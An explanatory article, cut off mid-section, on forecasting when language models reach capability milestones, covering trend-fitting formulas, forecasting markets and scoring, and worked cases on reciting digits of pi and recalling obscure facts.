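# Forecasting when language models will reach specific capability milestones

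## What a capability milestone is and how its date is forecast

Language models, the computer programs behind ChatGPT and its rivals, work by continuing text. Since about 2020 they have improved fast enough that people have tried to forecast when one will first reach a particular *capability milestone*. A milestone consists of a stated task, a score to reach on it, and the conditions under which the result counts. For example, *At least how many digits of Pi will an LLM be able to recall*, a question about large language models (LLMs) on the betting site Manifold, names a milestone because anybody can count digits up to the first wrong one. "Models will get good at mathematics" is too vague to be a milestone. Forecasters like narrow questions because an answer usually arrives within a few years and shows who was wrong.

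### How a language model produces text

A model reads and writes in *tokens*. A token may be a short word, a piece of a longer one, or a few digits. At each step the model takes in the text so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program picks one, adds it to the end of the text and runs the computation again, until it picks a special end mark or reaches a length limit. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of methods for making that pick, write the probability of a whole text as a product with one factor per token:

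P(text) = P(first token) × P(second | first) × P(third | first two) × …

Under *greedy decoding*, the program always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same output. The usual alternative is to draw a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, with a setting called temperature that makes the draw more or less random. Greedy decoding chooses each token only by its own probability, so it can miss a more probable text that begins with an unlikely token.

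Many milestones require long answers with no mistakes. The chance of producing one is the product of the chances of getting each step right, so even a small error rate per step can make failure likely. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model with a 3% chance of an implausible token at each draw. Over 500 tokens, at least one such token is almost certain, and it derails the rest of the answer because every later step builds on it. This is also why success on long tasks can come abruptly. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 500 steps without error in fewer than 1% of attempts, while one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time does so in about 61%.

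A model stores what it has learned in its *parameters*, adjustable numbers of which the largest models have hundreds of billions. During training, the developer runs the model on enormous amounts of text and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. *Training compute* is the total amount of arithmetic this takes, measured in FLOP. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* defines a FLOP as a single operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on floating-point numbers (the computer's version of decimals). *Estimation*, a guide to the research group Epoch AI's database of notable models, includes the compute used to train any earlier model that a developer used as a component and lists later fine-tuning separately.

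### The parts of a milestone

A usable milestone specifies a task, a threshold, the help allowed, a deadline and a judge. A hypothetical example is that within eighteen months, a language model will correctly answer at least 90 of 100 new crossword clues, with no web search and one attempt per clue, as marked by the editor who wrote the clues.

Suppose the best model today gets 70 clues right and is improving at a rate that would bring it to 90 in nineteen months (a formula below gives that figure). It would miss the milestone's deadline by a month. Now suppose the model gets two tries at each clue, and a clue counts if either try is right. If the tries succeed or fail independently, the model misses both on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of clues, so it scores about 91 and has already reached the milestone. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that doesn't know an obscure word will probably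 miss it both times, so the true gain would be smaller. Even so, a forecaster who skims the rule about attempts can be wrong by more than a year even after judging the model correctly.

Special training can matter as much. Metaculus' *What will the state-of-the-art language modelling performance on WikiText-103 be* (2021) asked forecasters to predict the best perplexity that models would reach two years later on a standard collection of Wikipedia articles. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next words a model is in effect choosing between, so lower is better. Only models "not trained on extra data" counted, which excluded any system trained on a large part of the web. The forecasters' combined answer was 15.5, and the result was 14.8, slightly better than they expected.

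The judge's ruling is the *resolution*. Metaculus, a site that collects forecasts from volunteers, compares a question's written criteria to a legal contract, and only its administrators may rule. They can also decline to give an answer, by ruling a question "ambiguous" if nobody can establish what happened, or "annulled" if the facts are clear but the question failed to provide for them. On Manifold, whoever wrote the question makes the ruling. According to the site's *FAQ*, the writer may use personal judgement, and moderators overturn a decision only in exceptional circumstances. Forecasting a loosely worded question there therefore partly means predicting how its writer will rule.

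### Three places to get a date from

One kind of trend plots performance against model size or training compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that when developers multiply training compute by ten, performance tends to improve by a predictable amount. It adds that this is an observed pattern and may break down beyond present experience. A score that rises by a fixed amount with each tenfold increase in compute follows a *log-linear trend*. With invented numbers, if a model trained with 10^24 FLOP scores 40% and one trained with 10^25 FLOP scores 50%, the trend reaches 90% at 10^29 FLOP.

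To get a date, the forecaster also has to predict when somebody will train a model with 10^29 FLOP. If the largest training runs grow tenfold every two years, that will happen eight years after the 10^25 run. An error in either forecast makes the date wrong. Better training methods can also make it wrong, because they let a model reach the same score with less compute.

A percentage also cannot rise in a straight line indefinitely. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), which covers training by trial and reward, therefore fits a *sigmoid*, an S-shaped curve, to the share of problems solved against the logarithm of compute. The score rises slowly at first, then steeply, and levels off near a ceiling. A sigmoid from 0 to 100% through the two invented points above reaches 90% at about 10^30.4 FLOP, which is nearly eleven years away, compared with eight years for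 the straight line.

A curve that fits early data well can still forecast poorly. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) reports a sigmoid fitted to HellaSwag accuracy from the early part of a training run. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the sensible ending to a short passage. The curve matched the data up to 80,000 training steps, but at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times the compute, it overestimated accuracy by 11 percentage points. On another test, Winogrande, the same method was off by only 2 points.

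The second source is a trend against calendar time. The forecaster plots the best score at each date and continues the line. Its slope combines the effects of compute, money and better methods, so the forecaster doesn't have to predict each one separately. This is convenient, but it is also the method's main weakness, because it gives no reason why the trend should continue. Dates are still informative. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) compared ways of predicting the next period's scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests for models. Using only the latest score cut the average error by about a third on yearly data and about a fifth on monthly data, compared with averaging all past scores. On monthly data, every method that modelled the trend did better still.

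The choice of curve can affect a forecast more than anything else. The testing organisation METR had fitted a steady doubling to measurements of the length of task that models can finish. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a sigmoid to the same measurements. Its steepest point fell in June 2025, which would mean that growth had already begun to slow. They do not present this as their own forecast, and they concede that the data alone cannot rule out either curve.

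The third source is a *base rate*, meaning how often or how fast models reached similar milestones in the past. Suppose that the best model once scored about 70% on each of 20 earlier tests, and that on 12 of them some model reached 90% within eighteen months. The forecaster then starts with a 60% probability for the crossword milestone, before considering anything specific to crosswords. The tests people still talk about are often the ones where models reached the milestone quickly, so a list made from memory will overstate the usual speed. Progress has generally been fast in any case. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) finds that the best score rose between 2020 and 2025 on every major benchmark it tracks, though scores passed 90% at different times on different benchmarks.

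### Two formulas for the crossing date

Some quantities have no upper limit, such as the longest list that a model can sort without a mistake. If such a quantity doubles at a steady pace,

crossing date = today + doubling time × log2(threshold / current value)

The base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the threshold and the current value is the number of doublings remaining. Suppose a model now sorts 50 items, the threshold is 800 and the doubling time is six months. The ratio is 16, or four doublings, so the date is two years away. If the doubling time is really five months, the wait is 20 months, and if it is seven, the wait is 28. For a threshold of 51,200 items, which is ten doublings away, the same range of doubling times gives a wait of 50 to 70 months. An error in the current value does not grow with distance in this way. A forecaster who thinks the model sorts 50 items when it sorts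 100 will predict a date one doubling time, or six months, too late, however distant the threshold.

A score between 0 and 1 needs a different treatment. Write s for the score and compute ln(s / (1 − s)), the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. This turns a sigmoid into a straight line, so the forecaster can fit a line to the converted scores and solve for the date:

crossing date = today + [ln(threshold / (1 − threshold)) − ln(s / (1 − s))] / slope

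If the crossword model scored 50% a year ago and 70% today, the converted scores are 0 and 0.85, so the slope is 0.85 a year. The 90% target converts to 2.20, which is 1.35 above today's value. Dividing 1.35 by the slope gives 1.59 years, the nineteen months used above. Adding 20 percentage points a year instead gives twelve months. The two methods differ far more for a 99% threshold, where the first gives about four years and five months and the second gives about a year and a half.

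*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to expect this shape. It assigns each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and assumes that the score is a sigmoid of the difference between them. The converted score is then a constant times (C − D), so it rises steadily with time if capability does. In a fit to 179 models and 38 benchmarks, the capability of the best models rose in roughly a straight line. The paper also notes that guessing on a four-option test scores about 25%, and that errors in a test can hold the best possible score below 100%. In such cases the forecaster should first rescale the score so that it runs from the real floor to the real ceiling.

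A modest error in the slope can shift the forecast date by months. On 100 questions, chance alone can easily move a score by three points. The crossword model is forecast to cross the threshold in 22 months if its true level a year ago was 53%, but in 17 months if it was 47%. For the 99% threshold, the same six-point uncertainty spreads the forecast date over more than fifteen months.

Ho and colleagues' data show a slope of 0.55 capability units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. They extrapolate a gain of 1.65 units by October 2028, three years after they wrote. That gain would arrive around March 2028 at the highest slope in the interval and around June 2029 at the lowest. This range reflects only uncertainty about the slope, not the possibility that the trend speeds up or slows down. They acknowledge that the forecast ignores whatever drives the trend.

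Forecasts are least reliable when scores are near zero. A model that goes from 1 right answer in 100 to 2 gains 0.70 on the converted scale, about as much as a model that goes from 50 to 67, so one lucky guess can look like a year's progress. Ho and colleagues suspect a related problem, that their method overrates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because few models have scored well on them yet.

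### What a forecast commits its maker to

The crossword forecaster now has a trend that reaches the threshold a month after the deadline and a base rate of 60%. She might reasonably say 50%, which means that about half of all the questions to which she gives 50% should come out Yes. A *median date* is the date that the event is equally likely to come before or after. An interval shows how sure she is of the timing. One Metaculus question asked when a language model would produce output of roughly human level, and the forecasters' median was 5 June 2024, with a range from May 2023 to February 2027. If those outer dates are the quartiles that the site marks on its graphs, the forecasters saw one chance in four of an earlier date and one in four of a later one, so the actual date should fall outside about half of all such ranges. The range extends more than twice as far after the median as before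 it, as one would expect when a slope slightly lower than estimated delays the date by more than a slightly higher one brings it forward.

The *Brier score* measures the accuracy of a probability forecast after the outcome is known. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with Yes as 1 and No as 0, averaged over questions. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Metaculus reports 0.108 for its combined forecasts on questions that resolved in 2021. A comment on the forum post *exploring metaculus community predictions* gives 0.127 over all questions and all the times at which forecasts stood. Neither figure can be compared with another site's unless the questions are the same, because easier questions tend to produce lower scores.

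The Brier score squares the error so that forecasters do best, on average, by reporting the probability they actually believe. Rules with this property are called *proper*. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes a simpler rule that lacks it, in which the score is the probability given to the correct outcome. Under that rule, a forecaster asked whether a fair die will show a six scores higher on average by answering 5% than by answering the honest 17%. Under the Brier score, the honest answer has the lower expected penalty, 0.139 against 0.153. Metaculus grades its forecasters with another proper rule, based on the logarithm of the probability, which penalizes false certainty much more heavily. A forecaster who says 99.9% and is wrong scores −6.9, against −4.6 for 99%, while the Brier score is nearly the same for both.

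Metaculus and Manifold combine many people's forecasts into one number in different ways. On Metaculus, people enter probabilities directly and stake no money. The site takes the median, giving recent forecasts more weight. In an example from Metaculus, three people forecast 80%, 60% and 20%, so the combined forecast is 60%. If the person at 60% withdraws, the combined forecast becomes 50%. One extreme forecast barely moves a median, but taking the median does not correct an error that most of the forecasters share.

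On Manifold, people trade shares with mana, a play currency that they cannot turn into cash. A share in Yes pays one mana if the answer is Yes and nothing otherwise, so a price of 0.75 implies a 75% chance. A trader who believes the true chance is 60% when the price is 0.50 expects to gain 0.10 mana per share by buying, which pushes the price up. Trades go first to other users' standing offers at stated prices and then to an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and takes the other side of the trade. One person can shift the probability more easily when a market has little mana in it, so the price there may reflect the view of whoever traded last.

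## Reciting the digits of pi

Pi makes a convenient memory test for a language model. Its digits look random, so the last few give no clue to the next one unless the model has stored the sequence. The question on Manifold asked how many digits a model would be able to recall by March 2024. It offered six thresholds, from 1,000 digits to 100 million. As a human comparison, Suresh Kumar Sharma of Rajasthan has held the recitation record since 2015 with 70,030 digits, according to DiMarco (2024), in *How many digits of Pi could you possibly need?*

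### The market's rules and prices

The question's writer wanted to know how much of a long, hard-to-compress number a model can learn from examples, so the rules let entrants train a model on pi directly. The prompt is the first ten digits, 3.141592653, and the count ends at the first wrong digit. A model that uses greedy decoding gets one run. If the output is random, the score is the lowest count from ten runs.

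The network has to be mostly off the shelf. An entrant may cut the network's vocabulary down to the ten digits, but may not attach extra memory or use "compiled" weights, which are parameters written directly by a program rather than learned from data. Several trusted people must present clear evidence of the result or, for longer runs, the question's writer must test the model personally. The test has to work on hardware available to consumers. A chatbot that runs only on its developer's servers could hardly qualify, so the question is mostly about whether some enthusiast will train a small model to recite pi and submit it.

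In December 2024, nine months after the date in the title, the 1,000-digit threshold had resolved as Yes and the other five were still trading. Their prices implied a 95% chance each for 10,000 and 100,000 digits, 20% for 1 million, 12% for 10 million and 14% for 100 million.

The last two prices contradict each other. A model that recites 100 million digits has also recited 10 million, so reaching 100 million can't be more probable than reaching 10 million. A trader could have bought a Yes share in 10 million for 0.12 mana and a No share in 100 million for 0.86, paying 0.98 for the pair. At least one of the two shares pays 1 mana whatever happens, and both pay if the best model stops between the two thresholds. Evidently nobody had thought this trade worth the trouble, because the guaranteed profit is only 0.02 mana per pair, shrinks as the trader's own purchases move the prices, and can't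 be collected until there is a ruling.

The drop from 95% to 20% is stranger. It implies a 75% chance that the best model would reach 100,000 digits but not a million, and the arithmetic below gives no reason to expect a barrier there. Traders may have known of an entry that had passed 100,000 digits and was awaiting a ruling, but there seems to be no public record of one. By December 2024 the prices no longer forecast technical progress. The title's deadline, read literally, had passed, and traders could only guess how the writer would rule or whether the writer would accept late entries. Five of the six thresholds are also unresolved, so the market can't be given a meaningful Brier score.

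### What GPT-2 recited without special training

The best-documented count of recited digits for an ordinary model is for GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. OpenAI trained the largest version, which has 1.5 billion parameters, on 40 gigabytes of text from web pages linked from Reddit, in about 12 passes. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) investigated whether outsiders could extract private training text from such a model. They used pi to show how much extraction depends on the prompt.

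With greedy decoding, the prompt "3.14159" produced the first 25 digits correctly. With a form of beam search, the same prompt produced 500. Beam search keeps several partial continuations and compares their total probabilities, so a single misleading token does less damage. With greedy decoding again, the prompt "pi is 3.14159" produced 799 digits, and "e begins 2.7182818, pi begins 3.14159" produced 824.

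All four results came from the same parameters, so GPT-2 had stored the later digits even when it failed to produce them. It may have failed early because decimal numbers in ordinary text rarely run to hundreds of digits, whereas the extra words make a long recitation of pi more likely than some other string of figures. A forecaster who asked in 2020 how many digits GPT-2 could recite might have heard 25 or 824, a 33-fold difference.

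The market's prompt of ten bare digits most resembles the prompt that produced 25 digits. Even with the best prompt, GPT-2 fell short of the lowest threshold. Nobody seems to have published comparable counts for models from 2025 and 2026, so a forecaster has one well-described model and no trend to extend. The forecaster can instead work out what reciting pi requires and who might supply it.

### How many parameters the digits need

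One bit is the information in the toss of a fair coin. If all ten digits are equally likely and the model cannot predict the next one, each digit carries log2(10) ≈ 3.32 bits. At that rate, 100,000 digits carry about 332,000 bits, and 100 million digits carry about 332 million.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how many bits a model can memorize by training it on random data, which has no patterns to learn. They built sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carries log2(2,048) = 11 bits and each sequence carries 704 bits. They then trained GPT-2-style models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters from scratch on these sequences.

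After training, they added up −log2 of the probability that the model gave to each correct token. The total is the number of bits that somebody with a copy of the model would still need in order to reconstruct the data. For N sequences,

bits memorized = (N × 64 × 11) − (sum of −log2 of the probability of each correct token)

A model that has learned nothing gives every token a probability of 1/2,048, so the second term equals the first and the result is zero. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1 has memorized everything. Random data contain no patterns, so any reduction in the second term has to come from memorization.

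The researchers then repeated the measurement with more and more sequences. The number of memorized bits rose and then levelled off, and they took the highest value, about 3.6 bits per parameter, as the model's capacity. Models of different widths and depths gave between 2.9 and 3.9 when each parameter was stored in 16 bits. Storing each one in 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra precision was not used for memorization. All of these figures are lower bounds, because training might miss the best possible setting of the parameters. Morris and colleagues note that Allen-Zhu and Li arrived at a lower figure in 2024, about 2 bits per parameter, by a method that reduces the precision of the stored numbers.

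Storing 100,000 digits of pi takes about 92,000 parameters at 3.6 bits per parameter, or about 166,000 at 2 bits. Reaching the 100-million-digit threshold takes between 92 million and 166 million parameters. That is five to eight times the size of the largest model in the random-data experiment, so the estimate assumes the ratio holds somewhat beyond the measured range. A model of that size is still small by current standards, since even the smallest version of GPT-2 has 124 million parameters.

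Lack of space can't be what stopped the largest GPT-2 from reciting more than 824 digits of pi. Even at 2 bits per parameter, its 1.5 billion parameters could store about 900 million digits, and 824 digits would take up fewer than 1,400 of them.

A user of Hugging Face, a site for publishing models, has shared a small network built for roughly this purpose. The network, *pi-predicter*, has about 550,000 parameters and was trained on the first 100,000 digits of pi. Storing all those digits would take 0.6 bits per parameter, well within the limit. Unlike a language model, it takes a position, such as 5,000, and returns the digit at that position, so it never has to continue a text or keep track of where it is. Its description gives no accuracy figure, so it is unclear how many of the 100,000 digits it gets right.

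### Why enough storage can still produce an early mistake

A model can have enough capacity in bits to store the digits of pi and still fail to recite them, because capacity is a total over all the data and a single wrong digit ends a recitation. In *memcap*, pngwn's small reproduction of the random-data experiment, a model with 8.44 million parameters trained on 16,000 random sequences containing 11,088,000 learnable bits. This was only 1.31 bits per parameter, far below capacity, but the model memorized 11,030,454 of the bits, or 99.5%, rather than all of them.

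The 99.5% figure is compatible with anything from a perfect recitation to about one wrong token in 18. If the missing 57,546 bits are spread evenly over the 1,008,000 tokens, the model gives each correct token a probability of about 96%, and greedy decoding picks the right token every time. But the shortfall could also be concentrated in fewer tokens. Greedy decoding picks a wrong token only if the right one has a probability of one half or less, which adds at least one bit to the shortfall. So there could be as many as 57,546 wrong tokens.

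If every digit has the same chance p of being right, and the result for one digit reveals nothing about another, then

chance of n correct digits in a row = p^n

average run length = p + p² + p³ + … = p / (1 − p)

With p = 0.999, the average run is 999 digits. The median is 692, because a few very long runs pull the average up. An even chance of reciting 1,000 digits requires p = 0.9993, an error rate of about one in 1,440 digits. A 90% chance requires a rate of about one in 9,500, and an even chance of reciting 100 million digits requires one in 144 million.

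The market's worst-of-ten rule makes 1,000 digits much harder to reach with random sampling. The lowest of ten random runs gets that far only if all ten do, which has probability p^10,000, where p is the chance of getting each digit right. A model with an even chance of reaching 1,000 digits on one run has about a 0.1% chance of doing so on all ten. Anyone entering would therefore use greedy decoding, which the rules encourage.

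Greedy decoding is deterministic, so p can only express the forecaster's uncertainty about where the first error will occur. GPT-2's results suggest that a constant p describes this uncertainty poorly. A run of 25 correct digits points to an error rate of roughly 1 in 26. At that rate, the chance of a 799-digit run would be about one in 40 trillion, yet GPT-2 produced one when two words were added to the prompt.

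The two longest runs also ended close together, at 799 and 824. If errors fell at random and the average run were about 800 digits, two independent runs would end within 25 digits of each other only about 3% of the time. Two runs are thin evidence, but it is more likely that GPT-2's stored digits became unreliable around that point. A forecaster who estimated p from the first 500 digits and extrapolated to 10,000 would miss such a change.

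### How much context fixes the place

To continue the sequence, a model has to identify where in pi it is. One way is to match the most recent digits. Short strings aren't enough, because they occur in many places, followed by different digits.

Suppose that the digits behave like random ones and the model has to cover the first N of them. There are about N²/2 pairs of places, and any two places share the same last k digits with probability 1/10^k. The expected number of matching pairs is therefore

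N² / (2 × 10^k)

For 100 million digits and k = 16, this comes to 0.5, so there will probably be at most one ambiguous pair and quite possibly none. With 12 digits of context, there would be about 5,000 pairs. The next digits differ in nine out of ten pairs, and a model that relied only on the last 12 digits could get only one member of each of those pairs right. It would make about 4,500 errors, the first after roughly 20,000 digits. Although shorter, the market's own ten-digit prompt is unlikely to be ambiguous, since it has only about a 1% chance of recurring anywhere in the first 100 million digits.

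| Digits to recite | Market price, December 2024 | Parameters needed at 3.6 and at 2 bits each | Error rate for an even chance | Digits of context needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | resolved Yes | 920 to 1,660 | 1 in 1,440 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 95% | 9,200 to 16,600 | 1 in 14,400 | 8 |
| 100,000 | 95% | 92,000 to 166,000 | 1 in 144,000 | 10 |
| 1 million | 20% | 0.92 to 1.66 million | 1 in 1.44 million | 12 |
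| 10 million | 12% | 9.2 to 16.6 million | 1 in 14.4 million | 14 |
| 100 million | 14% | 92 to 166 million | 1 in 144 million | 16 |

Sixteen digits take up only a few tokens, far fewer than current models can read at once. The model does need some of its parameters to find its place in pi from those digits. The measured capacity already accounts for a similar use of parameters, because the models in the random-data experiment also had to recognize each sequence from its opening tokens.

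Training for the top threshold would be a large but feasible project. A thousand passes over 100 million digits make 100 billion digits of training data. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026), in *Learning to Learn a Language*, trained a model of 300 million parameters on 150 billion tokens with four of Nvidia's H100 chips. Nobody appears to have tested whether a thousand passes would bring the error rate below one in 144 million. If a home computer generated 1,000 digits a second, a single run to check the result would take 28 hours.

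Reciting a million digits is much easier. By these estimates, it needs fewer than two million parameters and a hundredth of the training data. The 20% price makes sense if it reflects doubt about whether anybody would finish such a model, submit it and get a ruling, but it looks far too low as an estimate of what the technology could do.

### Why ordinary models stop so early

An entrant can train a model on the same million digits as often as necessary, but a general model learns from whatever text its developer has collected, and pi is a tiny part of that. The opening digits appear on many web pages, while the ten-thousandth is likely to appear only on pages devoted to pi. The number of times a digit appears in the training text therefore falls steeply with its position.

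Carlini and colleagues found a single web document in GPT-2's training data that listed many Reddit links, some of them dozens or hundreds of times. They prompted three sizes of GPT-2 with the text that all these links begin with and generated 10,000 continuations from each model. The largest model produced every link that occurred at least 33 times in the document, and none of the rarer ones they list. The models made about 12 passes through the data, so 33 occurrences amount to roughly 400 exposures. The smallest model produced none of the links.

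The largest GPT-2 also memorized some even rarer strings, including a random sequence of 87 characters that occurred ten times, all in one document. So a model can store at least a short stretch of text as patternless as pi after roughly 120 exposures. This one success is weak evidence of how many exposures a model would need to recite 10,000 digits without an error, because the researchers were looking for memorized text and had no reason to count the similar strings that the model had not memorized.

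Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) measured these observations systematically in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, using GPT-Neo, a family of models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters trained on a public collection of text called the Pile. They gave a model the first part of a passage from the Pile and counted the passage as memorized if greedy decoding reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly. Because most text occurs only once or twice, they deliberately picked many passages that occurred more often, up to about 900 times.

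Memorization rose log-linearly with model size. Each tenfold increase in parameters added 19 percentage points to the share of passages that a model reproduced. Memorization also rose log-linearly with the number of times a passage occurred in the training data, and models seldom reproduced passages that occurred only a few times. Prompt length mattered about as much as any other factor. The 6-billion-parameter model reproduced 33% of passages after a 50-token prompt and 65% after a 450-token one.

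To test whether larger models complete more passages only because they guess better, the researchers gave the same passages to GPT-2, which had trained on a different collection. It completed about 6% of them, mostly number sequences, repetitions and common phrases. A GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%. Most of the difference must come from GPT-Neo having seen the passages in training.

The prompt-length result suggests that the start of a recitation should be unusually risky, because ten digits are a very short prompt and each correct digit the model produces adds context for the next. GPT-2's failure after 25 digits fits this. Further along, the model has more context to work from, but it has seen those digits less often in training. The chance of an error therefore probably falls and later rises again, which is another reason to distrust a constant p.

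The 19-point slope doesn't provide a forecast for pi, because reciting more digits requires a longer run on one particular passage, and a larger share of memorized passages doesn't translate into that. The slope also can't continue all the way to 100%. A straight line from 40% at 1.3 billion parameters gets there at about 1.9 trillion, but a model of that size would then have to reproduce even passages it had barely encountered. The 40% itself depends on the researchers' choice of heavily repeated passages. In a random sample of the Pile, they could show only that the 6-billion-parameter model had memorized at least 1%.

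A forecaster would like to know in advance which passages a model will memorize. Biderman and colleagues tried in 2023 to predict this for a large model from the behaviour of smaller ones. The Reddit links suggest that a small model may not reveal what a larger one will memorize. Even when Carlini and colleagues made the task easier by also supplying the first six characters of each link's unique part, the smallest GPT-2 produced only the link that occurred 359 times. Testing only that model would not have shown which of the other links the largest version would reproduce. Similarly, the number of digits of pi that a small model can recite could underestimate how many a large one can.

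Training a model for longer can close part of the gap without making it larger, even on random data. When Morris and colleagues trained one model on its largest data set, eight million sequences, it stored only a little over half as many bits as it had from smaller sets, and they expected further passes to bring it closer to capacity. Removing duplicate pages from the training text has the opposite effect. Future general models could therefore be larger than their predecessors and still recite no more of pi.

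### Recalling pi and computing it

A short computer program can produce any number of digits of pi, given enough time. A million digits of pi therefore have low Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string. The storage estimate of 3.32 bits per digit holds only for a model that has no such program and treats the digits as random.

The most direct evidence so far on whether a model could discover the rule from the digits comes from an experiment by Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich. They trained their model entirely on artificial sequences, each generated by a new, randomly chosen rule. Since no rule came up twice, memorizing sequences was useless, and the model could improve only by getting better at working out a rule from the symbols already shown. They then fixed its parameters and gave it sequences it had never seen, including the binary digits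 of pi.

The loss on each prediction was −log2 of the probability given to the correct symbol, so guessing evenly between 0 and 1 gives a loss of one bit. On the Rudin–Shapiro sequence, where each term follows from a simple property of its position but nearby terms look unrelated, the loss fell to 0.04 bits by a million symbols. On a sequence that marks which whole numbers are prime, it fell to 0.28, better than the 0.37 that a predictor would have if it used only the fact that primes become rarer as numbers grow. On pi, the loss stayed at one bit through a million digits, no better than guessing.

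Results from one fairly small model can't show that no model would ever find the rule. Still, the researchers' explanation seems right for forecasting purposes: the sequence is computable, but the digits seen so far do not reveal how to compute it. Another obstacle is that a language model does a roughly fixed amount of arithmetic for each token, while the usual methods of computing pi need more work for later digits.

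Training a model on the first million digits should therefore give it no advantage in predicting the next one. It has a one in ten chance of guessing that digit, and by the run-length formula it would correctly recite an average of 0.11 digits past the first million before its first error. An entrant who wants a model to recite ten million digits has to train it on all ten million.

General chatbots, by contrast, are trained on text that includes formulas for pi and programs that compute it. One that can run code could print a million digits by writing a few lines, even if it had memorized only the first dozen. The market excludes this method by requiring the model to learn the digits from data, with no external structure to extend its memory. If tools were allowed, the same thresholds would test programming, and reaching even 100 million digits would depend mainly on computing time and output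 limits.

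## Recalling obscure facts

General models learn facts much as they learn the digits of pi, through repetition in their training text. Many pages connect Dante with Florence, but only two or three may give the year a minor bridge opened. A recall milestone is usually a target percentage on short questions with one right answer each, and the test is usually "closed-book", meaning without web search. Forecasters have had an unusually straight trend to extend, and the best-known extrapolation gave an estimated model size millions of times that of the largest model in its data.

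### An extrapolation to a quintillion parameters

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, investigated how a model's accuracy depends on the number of training documents that support an answer. For each question, they counted the documents that mention both its subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where Dante was born. The count is rough, because in a sample of 300 that they checked by hand, only 33% of the documents contained enough to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant.

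Accuracy on trivia questions closely followed the number of relevant documents in the training data. For the largest model in BLOOM, a family of openly released multilingual models, accuracy rose from 25% to above 55% as that number went from ten to 10,000. This model has 176 billion parameters. Questions with few relevant documents might simply be harder, so the researchers also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy dropped most on the questions that had lost many documents, which suggests that the documents themselves improve accuracy.

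They then took questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, and plotted accuracy against the logarithm of model size. The BLOOM models, from 560 million to 176 billion parameters, lay almost exactly on a straight line (R² = 0.98). If the trend continued, a model would need more than 10^18 parameters to match human accuracy on these questions.

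The data cover a 300-fold range of model sizes, and the extrapolation extends another factor of 5.7 million beyond it. Over an extrapolation that long, a slope only 20% steeper would cut the required size by a factor of 13. A high R² doesn't make the extrapolation reliable, because it measures the fit only within the range of the data.

The estimate also holds the training text and objective fixed across the BLOOM models, none of which could search. The human raters could read the relevant passage before answering, so 10^18 is the size at which a model working from memory would match people who had that help. When Kandpal and colleagues gave a different family of models the right paragraph, accuracy rose sharply, especially on questions about rare facts. Even three paragraphs chosen by a simple keyword search helped.

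Nobody seems to have tested current models on the same rare questions, so the forecast can only be tested indirectly. One option is SimpleQA, a 2024 set of short factual questions. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) describes a corrected version with 1,000 questions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in its September 2025 ranking, in which models could not use tools. Comparable results for the leading closed models of 2026 seem to be unpublished.

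*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) provides a longer series, testing 201 models on the same obscure questions without search. GPT-4, from March 2023, scored 68.6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, from March 2025, scored 79.5%, and GPT-5.5 Pro, from 2026, scored 83.4%. Li leaves newer Gemini models out of his ranking because he used one of them to sort the questions. A gain of about 15 points in three years is slow by the standards of other benchmarks. It fits Kandpal and colleagues' conclusion that models must grow a great deal to recall more rare facts, although it can't confirm a figure as remote as 10^18.

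### Why recall follows the logarithm of size

The number of facts a model can store grows much faster than the logarithm of its size. In *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) trained small models on a table of 10 million companies, with facts written as triples such as (SpaceX, CEO, Elon Musk). They defined a model's capacity as the largest number of facts it could be trained on and still return at least 95% of them exactly. Capacity grew linearly with the number of parameters, and a line fitted to the smallest models correctly predicted the capacity of a model about eight times larger.

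Capacity also depended on how many times the model went through the facts:

capacity = C* − a × e^(−b × passes)

Here C* is the limit that further training approaches, and a and b are constants. The models came close to the limit after about 1,000 passes. With fewer than about 35, they could hardly memorize anything to the 95% standard, and developers commonly train a general model on its text for only about one pass. Facts learned later also overwrote earlier ones, which is especially damaging to facts that come up rarely. Lu and colleagues estimate that memorizing all 15 billion facts in Wikidata, a public database, would take a trillion parameters and 100 passes. To get that estimate, they extended their line from models of half a billion parameters, which are about 2,000 times smaller.

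A model ten times larger can hold about ten times as many facts, but its test score rises by only a fixed amount because people write about some facts far more often than others. The frequencies of facts roughly follow a power law, in which the k-th most common fact appears with frequency proportional to 1/k^a. With a = 1, the thousandth fact appears a thousandth as often as the first.

Suppose that there are M facts in all, that a model stores the K most common ones, and that a test asks about each fact in proportion to how often people mention it. Then

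score = (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K) / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/M) ≈ ln K / ln M

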